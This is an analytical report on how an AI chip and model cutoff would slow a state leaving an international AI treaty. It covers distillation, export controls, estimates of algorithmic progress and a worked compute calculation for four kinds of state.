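Distillation appears to be common, though the evidence comes mainly from companies that compete with those they accuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

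Reuters' sources suggest that safeguards against distillation have slowed two Chinese laboratories. One said that better safeguards were partly why Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, was late. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing distillation would first slow post-training, which teaches a model to perform particular tasks well. Losing remote compute would mainly hurt pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But it may also slow post-training, which is taking a growing share of computing. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Qian, that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while pretraining's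 share falls from 67% to 7%. A laboratory that could no longer copy other models' answers would therefore have to do more post-training itself, with fewer chips.

Copying also seems to work better for some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions have them on, so anyone collecting answers from those versions would get many refusals to questions about cyberattacks. K3 could also be weak here because Moonshot put less work into that skill.

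### Did the controls fail?

Some analysts think Chinese laboratories have adapted to the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated belief that hardware decides who leads in AI. It says that smugglers get around them and that developers can improve models through better algorithms, memory management and synthetic data. As evidence, it cites DeepSeek's success and the fact that Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind the leaders. If the paper is right, a withdrawing state might keep improving its models for years after a cutoff.

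The same record supports another explanation, that the gap may have stayed small because Chinese laboratories kept getting chips and could copy American discoveries. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 were about a quarter of 1% of the A800s and H800s sold to China. China had enough chips for hundreds of such runs, so V3 was a poor test of whether a laboratory can do without new ones. A laboratory that copies the leader after a fixed delay will also stay the same number of months behind, however little it could achieve alone.

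CSIS adds that the effect of the controls may be delayed. It argues that China can match current American training runs by combining legal, smuggled and domestic chips, but that this will stop working if a frontier run in 2030 needs millions of chips. In that case, the small gap so far would be a poor predictor of the future gap.

The second explanation fits the evidence better, but nobody has yet separated the effects of chips and copying. The new rental restrictions offer a chance to do so. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than DeepSeek and Z.ai do, so if chips matter most, they should fall further behind during 2027. If all four slow down by similar amounts, the crackdown on distillation is a more likely cause. The comparison will be imperfect because both measures tightened in the same autumn and Moonshot is exposed to both. CAISI's private tests would be more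 informative than release dates, since a company can rush out a minor update or wait to finish a better model.

A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would show how far domestic hardware can replace Nvidia's, which Chan calls the real benchmark. But it would not show how much the developer had learned from American models. That would become clear only if American laboratories stopped advancing for a year or more. Chinese laboratories that relied on copying would then slow down as they caught up, while those that relied mainly on original research would move ahead. A state that left a treaty freezing the other members' models would face the same conditions.

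### Why a full cutoff would be harsher

Under the controls, Chinese companies could turn to another source of chips each time the United States closed one. A treaty coalition would try to close every source at once. Moonshot's fear of a year between releases is only about losing rented chips, while other Chinese companies are still adding domestic chips made partly with foreign memory.

The cutoff would probably include access to the best foreign models. Moonshot could turn to Google and Meta when Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to copy, but a state that left the treaty might lose access to every provider. It would keep the model outputs it had already collected. If the 200 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 1,000 tokens each, the text would fit on a single hard drive. The state would also keep any models whose weights were public, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

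Those downloads could be more useful to an importer than training its own models. A state with few chips and no leading laboratory could start with a model like Kimi K3 on the day it left the treaty and skip several years of work. This would give it a forbidden capability only if the treaty's limit was below what developers had already published.

A state near the frontier would gain much less from copying. Suppose China left a treaty under which American models had stopped improving, and its own models were seven months behind. Copying could give it at most those seven months of American progress, because once it caught up it would have no better models to learn from. If the United States left with the best models in the world, it would gain almost nothing from copying.

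A laboratory can still train a model on the model's own output. It can have the model attempt a problem thousands of times, keep the attempts that pass an automatic check, and train on those. This can take a model beyond the best examples in its training data, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But generating the attempts takes a great deal of computation, which a state that has left the treaty can no longer buy.

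## Studies of software progress on a fixed stock of chips

A state that cannot buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by improving its methods. A common estimate is that laboratories' improved methods cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. But no frontier laboratory has spent several years improving its models on a constant number of chips, so researchers use small experiments, spending records and economic models to estimate what would happen.

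### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a laboratory needed 9 × 10^24 operations last year to train a model to a certain test score, and this year's methods reach the same score with 3 × 10^24. The new methods are three times as efficient, so the laboratory could train an equally good model on a third of its chips. It could also use all its chips to train a better model, one that would previously have needed three times as many, which is what a state in a breakout sprint would want.

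Researchers call this factor of three a compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as f(C), where a new method using C/f(C) operations performs as well as an old method using C. The gain is a function of C because a method may help large training runs more than small ones.

A threefold gain in effective compute would improve a model substantially but not transform it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points, so a threefold increase would add about 7. That is less than half the 16-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8.

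The usual historical figure for software progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). According to Gundlach and colleagues, that paper found that efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a similar figure, 3.5-fold a year, by another method.

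Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI, puts the results of many tests on a single scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites it for a doubling every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's range was 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no progress. MIRI's estimate, also from December 2025, was 16 to 60 times a year.

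MIRI's number is so high because it measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls after a leading developer has shown that such a model is possible. The follower's total doesn't include the leader's computation. As with distillation, only a state that starts behind could improve at something like this rate, and only until it catches up.

The other estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The figure of 2.8 is for pretraining alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason step by step improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, though reasoning models also cost more to run. The newer figures are less certain because developers have disclosed little about their computation since 2024.

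Even the historical rate may be too high. Later models were usually also bigger, so a statistical estimate of the gains from better methods can include some of the effect of size. One correction for this would cut the total gain over the whole period by about a factor of ten, lowering the yearly improvement from a factor of about 2.8 to 2.2.

### Gains that needed bigger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains in small language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much training computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

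They then trained LSTMs and the transformers that replaced them after 2017, in sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size of a notable training run in 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

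Developers had also been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale, and again helped large runs most. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave a combined gain of only 2.6-fold. The three factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of it when measured in doublings. At a scale of 10^16 operations, the same ideas might have produced only about a 20-fold gain in a decade.

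Extrapolating past efficiency gains to a fixed stock of chips can overstate progress. Mixture-of-experts transformers, the type DeepSeek uses, appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, provided training runs keep growing. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays at about twofold. The yearly gain over the LSTM comes from larger runs, so it would end when the runs stopped growing.

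A withdrawing state with millions of chips would still get the full benefit of any method that works best at large scale, but it would lose the further gain from using that method at ever larger scales. As a rough estimate from the study's figures, if a laboratory had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then kept its computation constant until 2023, later improvements would have given it a gain of at most about 9.6-fold (3.7 × 2.6), or 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues could not account for another factor of 6.5 in the historical total. If all of it came after 2017 and did not depend on scale, the rate would have been about twofold a year.

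The exact numbers are open to doubt because the paper extends its trend to runs about a million times larger than its smallest ones and leaves out reasoning and most improvements in data. Ho and colleagues looked for the same dependence on scale in their own data and found it negligible. But their analysis could not easily separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. A controlled experiment can, so the evidence favours at least some dependence on scale.

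Software progress may depend on scale partly because developers have had more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. They add that developers had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed computing budget while their budgets were growing. A laboratory that expected no more chips would look for different methods, as many university researchers already do.

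*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly predicts that some improvements would continue even if the world's computing power froze, but finds that the largest past gains depended on computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that some research needs many chips at once even though it uses little computation in total. For example, engineers can test a new way to spread a model over thousands of chips without fully training the model, but they still need that many chips to run the test. China or the United States could still do such work after a cutoff, but a small importer might not be able to.

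### How quickly progress would slow

New ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the effort that goes into research and k is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra effort helps. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the effort consists entirely of computation for experiments. On that assumption, AI capabilities improve in proportion to the growth of computing power, so halving the growth of computing power eventually halves the growth of capabilities.

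They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of a software task that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, developed the measure. OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly after about 2028. Using that projection, they calculate that the time horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

A cutoff would be more abrupt, but the same equation implies that algorithmic progress would fade gradually. If β and λ both equal 1 and E stops growing, A rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same multiple. If a state's algorithms had been improving threefold a year, they would be 2.1 times as efficient one year after the cutoff, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three. Their proportional rate of improvement would drop to half after about 11 months and to a tenth after about eight years.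 The state would also immediately lose the growth that came from new chips.

The assumption that only computation matters is hard to test, because chips, researchers and capabilities all grew together. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rose similarly with training computation in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. This supports the part of their theory that links training computation to capability, but it cannot show whether laboratories could have found the same algorithms with fewer experiments.

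### Researchers in place of experiments

A state with too few chips could hire more researchers to plan its experiments better. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers' pay rises 10% relative to the price of computation and laboratories respond by using 20% more computation per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

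If the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers is above 1, researchers can replace much of the missing computation, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computation eventually limits research output. Suppose chips and researchers start with equal weight in a standard production formula, and a state then increases its research workforce a hundredfold without adding chips. Research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more researchers can never raise it beyond double.

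Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the laboratories used far more of it per researcher. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computation and researchers good substitutes.

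The second model counts experiments close to the size of the laboratory's largest training runs, not raw computation. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

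The data are too limited to show which model is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The authors had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. A later Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that research used about nine times as much computation as final training runs. A wrong ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second model could be badly wrong.

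Under the second model, a state whose chip stock had stopped growing could keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments, because its largest training runs would no longer get bigger. At growing laboratories, each such experiment takes more and more compute. The state's progress could still speed up if its researchers got better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, because each chip would then support more useful tests.

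### AI systems as the researchers

A state can supplement its human researchers with AI systems run on the chips it already has, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems. If the systems then find still better algorithms, progress could speed up without new hardware. Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson of Forethought, set out the case that this could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion.

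One study estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. If future systems were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The study puts the uncertainty in this figure at a factor of ten either way. Chips running these AI researchers could not run experiments at the same time, so a state with a fixed stock would have to divide it between the two.

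Whether progress then speeds up depends on r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress slows when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1, because each improvement in software then adds enough AI labour to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using averages from those estimates, they find each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

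The calculation leaves out limits on computation and data, and in two of the three areas the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The authors also note that the estimates come from years when laboratories had more chips every year. Some of the apparent return to research may have come from those chips, so r would probably be lower after a cutoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of how AI might replace human researchers, also leaves out limits on computation for training and experiments.

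Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to speed up without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, which they put at about 1; the increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index; and the 6.5 points gained from each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. Progress speeds up if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

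They estimate that the current figure is at most about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. The authors think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, but they expect the figure to rise with newer models, so it could pass 15% by the time a state left a treaty.

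Feedback below the threshold would still slow the decline. The table applies the equation for algorithmic progress to a state whose numbers of chips and human researchers stop growing. In every case, algorithmic efficiency initially grows threefold a year. The figures are multiples of the state's algorithmic efficiency on the day of the cutoff.

| What happens to research | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
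|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort stays constant | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| AI adds 9% per index point | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| The historical pace continues | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| AI does all the research, with no limit from chips | 4.2 | About 150 | No finite value |

With AI adding 9% per point, the pace of improvement takes about 25 months to halve, compared with 11 months without AI's help. The last row uses the averages from Chan and colleagues, and its formula reaches infinity after about 28 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is physically impossible, but it shows how much depends on whether AI can take over all of the research and whether experiments remain a limit.

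Some evidence suggests that current AI systems quickly run out of improvements to make. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human improvements cost about $2,500 in labour per 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. An AI system may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others. For example, if a piece of software already runs at 50% of the best possible speed, even a perfect programmer could only double its speed.

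Progress might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than work that needs judgement or slow physical experiments. A state could therefore reach a forbidden capability in cyberattacks well before one in biology.

A cutoff would also break a feedback loop that helps AI companies today. Better models bring in more money, which the companies spend on chips to train still better models. After a cutoff, an importer could not use extra money to get more chips, and a partial producer could get only a few more because of the shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

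### The AI Futures Project's model of a small project

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario is one of the few published attempts to model AI research with very little computing power. It assumes that a secret project hides about 500,000 H100e, about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. The rest of the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of it in AI research. The group forecasts that such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because the group considers computing power a key driver of progress.

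The group's rule that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster gives a similar result. With a thirtieth of the computing power, a year's work at a leading laboratory would take about 11 years. This checks the model's consistency but is not independent evidence for the rule.

Most withdrawing states would be in a different position from the secret project. China might keep about 4.8 million H100e on its own territory, nearly ten times as much as the secret project. On the same rule, it would work about five times faster, so what would take the secret project more than a decade would take China more than two years. China also would not have to hide its data centres, and it could openly use its best AI systems for research. The group expects a secret project to have great difficulty using such systems for research, because the deal's inspectors would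 monitor how people use them.

The forecast also depends on how much the secret project learns from the research that *Plan A* requires companies to publish. The group tries to limit what the project learns by having legal AI development rely more on adding chips than on improving algorithms.

One critic asked whether the model allows for a rush to develop a brain-like design that needs far less computation. The group replied that sudden design improvements that work well with little computing power have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. This is a fair argument about the average case, but a single such discovery would make the forecast useless. Another critic thinks that millions of expert-level AI systems would produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of the rules. The group relies on monitoring to prevent that, but a state that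 left the treaty would no longer have to accept monitoring.

### Moving chips from customers to research

A company that splits its computing evenly between research and commercial services, as OpenAI did in 2025, could roughly double its research computing by shutting down those services and giving their chips to its laboratories, though this would be a one-time gain. Chips poorly suited to training would still be useful, because the laboratories could use them to run automated researchers instead of chatbots.

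The benefit would be largest at the start. If research effort consists only of computation and otherwise stays constant, doubling it raises the first year's gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2.1-fold to 3.2-fold. But the state would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so its pace of improvement would still fall to half the pre-cutoff rate after about 16 months, compared with 11 without the additional chips. If the laboratories also used the additional chips for training, they could double the size of their largest runs, but this too would be a one-time gain.

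This gain could be much larger if the treaty restricted research but left commercial AI alone. A member might then have 90% of its AI chips serving customers when it left. Moving all of these chips to research would increase its research computing tenfold and could raise the first year's gain to about 12-fold. The 12-fold estimate assumes that ten times the computing produces ten times the research. That is optimistic, because teams would duplicate each other's work and there might not be enough researchers to plan the experiments.

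Laboratories have already begun a similar shift within their research computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A state that left the treaty after its laboratories had moved most of their computation into research would have little more to redirect.

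## A worked calculation for four kinds of state

Two short formulas combine the estimates of chip counts, failures, factory output and software progress. Most of the inputs come from published sources, but the results are this report's own arithmetic, which nobody else has checked. They show the rough size of the slowdown and are not a forecast for any real country.

A state's chips change from one year to the next like this:

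stock next year = stock now × (1 − attrition) + new domestic chips + leaked imports

Leaked imports are chips that smugglers bring in despite the cutoff. What the chips can do in a training run is:

effective compute = stock × run time × utilisation × algorithmic gain

Utilisation is the share of their nominal speed that the chips reach in practice.

### A check of scale

One million H100e, each with a nominal speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is six times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists.

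The assumed speed is a fifth of the H100's 8-bit peak, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second. This speed is realistic, since DeepSeek reached about a sixth of the peak when it trained V3.

However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a run six times larger is no longer exceptional. If frontier runs have grown fivefold a year since then, a frontier run in November 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 operations. A state with a million H100e would therefore be roughly level with the current frontier.

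The United States could start such a run at once, because Colossus 2 alone has about 1.5 million H100e. China has enough chips in total but no site of that size. Its Horinger data centre, with 81,000 H100e, would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, half the number used to train Grok 4.

### From fifteenfold growth to less than threefold

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in the computation used to train frontier language models at fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A state that got no new chips and lost 9% of its existing ones each year would see its effective compute grow only about 2.7-fold a year (0.91 × 3).

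Growth compounds, so the rates should be compared by their logarithms. Log 2.7 / log 15 is 37%, which means the state would keep a little over a third of its former pace. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth of training computation is fourfold to sixfold, and using those figures changes the result only to 40% and 35% respectively.

Better algorithms supplied 41% of the earlier growth. If a stall is defined as falling below half the former pace, the state would stall on the day of the cutoff, even if its researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate. It would keep half the pace only if algorithms had been improving about sixfold a year, which is near the top of the usual estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects a similar dependence on algorithms if investors, not a treaty, stop the growth in computation.

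The best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024, and 37% of that is about 5 points. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain gives a slightly higher estimate. Either way, progress would slow to roughly the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for models without step-by-step reasoning.

The state could still do larger training runs by using the same chips for longer. But a run ten times larger would take ten times as long, so a 90-day run would become a run of about two and a half years. Laboratories' training runs formerly grew tenfold in 17 months.

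Threefold algorithmic progress is itself too generous after a cutoff, because researchers need chips for experiments. The calculations for the four states use this equation instead:

dA/dt = ln 3 × (S / S₀) × A^0.56

A is the algorithmic gain since the exit, and S / S₀ is the state's current chip stock as a share of all the chips it used before it left, including rented ones. Research therefore slows as the state loses chips. The factor A^0.56 represents help from AI systems and is based on Cunningham and colleagues' upper estimate that each index point makes AI research 9% more productive.

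### Inputs for the four states

| State | Chips used before exit (H100e) | Chips left the next day | New domestic chips a year | Leaked imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial producer like China | 6 million | 4.8 million | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Leader like the United States | 36 million | 36 million | 0 | 0 |
| Importer with chips on its soil | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 20,000 |
| State that mostly rents | 1 million | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

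All four states lose 9% of their chips a year. The opening stocks of China and the United States come from the earlier chip counts and the world total of 50 million H100e. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which agrees well with that total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, which would grow to only about 41 million by the end of the year at the same rate. With that lower total, the American stock would be nearer 30 million, but the growth multiples below would not change.

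The counts are also slightly high because neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have worn out. With 9% attrition, the true figure for a stock growing 2.6-fold a year would be about a tenth lower.

China's domestic production is the hardest input to choose. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, but only about 240,000 of them use Chinese-made HBM. Those come to about 120,000 H100e. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

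The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use ordinary, slower memory. They suit processing prompts but would be poor at training, so the calculation leaves them out.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly. In the same analysis, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. If the cutoff froze its production lines at that size, a full year's output would support three to four times as many Huawei accelerators as in 2026, or about 400,000 H100e. This is higher than 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output (about 230,000 H100e) because it includes a full year's output from the lines added during 2026.

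The importer is hypothetical, but it could plausibly have a million H100e. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 and uses 1.1 gigawatts, so a million would need roughly 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a five-gigawatt campus.

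The renter uses as many chips as the importer, but an assumed 90% of them are abroad. Both states smuggle in 20,000 H100e a year, about what Russia's chip-smuggling budget would buy at four times the normal price.

### After one year and three years

This table shows each state's effective compute as a multiple of what it had the day before it left the treaty, with run time and utilisation unchanged. The last column converts the three-year result into months of progress at the former fifteenfold pace.

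| State | Chips after 1 year | Chips after 3 years | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | Months of former progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial producer | 4.9 million | 5.0 million | 1.7 | 4.9 | 7 |
| Leader | 33 million | 27 million | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Importer | 930,000 | 810,000 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Renter | 110,000 | 130,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 | None |
| No cutoff | | | 15 | 3,375 | 36 |

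Three of the states make about as much progress in three years as they used to make in seven months. The partial producer loses a fifth of its chips on the first day, but after that its factories and smugglers supply slightly more chips than fail. The leader loses no chips on the first day but loses a quarter of its stock over the three years.

After that, the partial producer does better. In the third year, its effective compute grows at about 17% of the former pace, compared with 12% for the leader. If a stall means that growth has fallen to a tenth of the former pace, the leader stalls after about three years and the partial producer after more than six, provided its factories keep running that long.

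The importer's result is too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the importer's own researchers were improving algorithms threefold a year, but many importers adopt methods from abroad and would have few people able to continue the work alone. It also assumes that the state can run every chip on its soil. If foreign companies owned half of the chips and permanently locked them, effective compute after three years would be 1.4 times the starting level instead of 5.4 times.

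The renter is left with a tenth of its chips, which also cuts its experiments to a tenth. After three years it still has less than a fifth of the effective compute it had before leaving. Smuggling matters more to the renter than to any of the other states, because it is the only reason the renter's stock grows. The same 20,000 H100e that add 2% a year to the importer's stock add 20% to the renter's.

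None of this includes damage to the wider economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a Chinese government might have to divert more money and engineers to keep other industries going.

### What an all-out sprint adds

A state in a breakout sprint would also train for longer and take chips away from commercial services. Each of these gives a large gain, but only once.

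Extending a run from 90 days to nine months triples the number of operations, but the laboratory generally has to keep the methods it had when the run began. If methods improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that finishes on a given date has effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. The best length is 11 months if methods improve threefold a year, and 22 months if g halves. Long runs therefore become more attractive the longer a cutoff lasts.

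Epoch AI similarly concludes that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile under current conditions. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they will reach nine months around 2027. A state that left the treaty after that would already have used up much of the gain from longer runs.

For a state that had split its chips evenly, closing commercial services would double the number available for research and training.

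Suppose a state doubles the chips it uses for research and training on the day it leaves, and switches from 90-day runs to nine-month runs. Effective compute then grows about tenfold in the first year for the partial producer and twelvefold for the leader, after allowing for the older methods used in the longer runs. That equals 10 or 11 months of progress at the former rate. A coalition judging by the state's new models might decide after a year that the cutoff had failed.

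Progress slows after the first year. Over three years, both states gain about 19 months of progress at the former pace, but only eight or nine of those months come from the second and third years combined. If AI systems don't help with research, the three-year total is between 15 and 16 months. These results also assume that doubling the chips doubles the research, which is optimistic.

### Which inputs matter most

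The next table shows the partial producer's effective compute after three years when one input changes at a time. In the basic calculation, the figure is 4.9.

| Input | Less favourable assumption | Result | More favourable assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips moved from commercial services | None | 4.9 | Enough to double research and training | 26 |
| Algorithmic progress | No help from AI | 3.1 | Threefold a year continues | 22 |
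| Run length | 90 days | 4.9 | Nine months | 12 |
| New domestic chips a year | 100,000 | 3.7 | 1 million | 8.0 |
| Share of chips rented abroad | 36% | 3.4 | None | 7.4 |
| Leaked imports a year | None | 4.5 | 500,000 | 6.9 |
| Attrition | 15% | 3.8 | 3% | 6.4 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 3.7 | 50% | 6.1 |

Software progress and the transfer of commercial chips affect the result far more than how fast chips fail. Varying the failure rate across its whole plausible range changes the result by less than a factor of two, while the two assumptions about algorithms differ sevenfold. Better failure records would therefore narrow the estimate only a little, and much less than an experiment that held a laboratory's chips constant for a year.

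The figure of 3.1 follows the assumption of Whitfill and colleagues that only computation for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Their forecasts use a simpler long-run rule, in which capability grows in proportion to computation. That rule doesn't make sense for a shrinking stock, because it implies that a state's algorithms would get worse each year, and researchers do not forget their methods. The rule works while computation is growing fast, because progress then settles to its long-run rate within months. After a cutoff, progress adjusts more slowly, and this adjustment accounts for most of the change in the first few years.

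Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as chips. Suppose the two have equal weight, ideas get harder to find at the rate assumed here, and a state increases its research staff by half every year while losing 9% of its chips. Algorithms would eventually improve by about 17% a year and effective compute would grow by about 6%. Progress would continue indefinitely at roughly 2% of its former pace.

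The sensitivity table leaves out the opposite extreme, in which AI systems take over all research and chips do not limit it, because that case has no finite result. This possibility is the main way the calculation could be badly wrong.

The renter's result depends almost entirely on where its chips are. If it kept half of them at home instead of a tenth, its effective compute after three years would be 1.4 times the starting level instead of 0.19 times. A government that expected to leave a treaty could improve its position more by moving data centres home than by any later work on software.

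Domestic production has a modest effect over three years but could become the largest factor later. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about one million H100e of Huawei accelerators a year by 2028. In an optimistic case, it would support 12 to 18 million in 2030, which would more than double the partial producer's stock in a single year. That case requires China to expand its HBM wafer production about 18-fold from the end of 2026, and a cutoff of foreign chipmaking machines would make this much harder. As a cutoff goes on, its effect depends more on ASML and the Japanese toolmakers withholding machines and less on Nvidia withholding chips.

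### If the other members keep their limits

When the remaining members do not advance the frontier, a withdrawing state has only a fixed gap to close. A state seven months behind needs 15^(7/12), or about 4.9, times its present effective compute to catch up. In the basic calculation, the partial producer reaches the frontier after about three years. If it had twice the chips and immediately began one long training run, it could do so in seven to nine months, provided it could connect enough of its chips for that run.

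Copying would shorten the wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that secretly restarts development while a leader six months ahead stays paused. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the main numbers from an AI Futures Project scenario and treats them as illustrations. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

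The follower needs less time to catch up if it waits before breaking out, because its stock of chips keeps growing while it obeys the treaty. It can catch up in 8.6 months if it breaks out after 12 months of pause, and in 5.7 months if it breaks out after 24.

Gan's follower keeps receiving chips after it breaks out. A cutoff would stop that, so the last two columns below show the results of Gan's equation with the follower's computing power fixed at its level on the day it leaves.

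| When the follower leaves | Chips keep growing (Gan) | Chips frozen | Chips frozen and no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 15 months | 39 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 10 months | 19 months |
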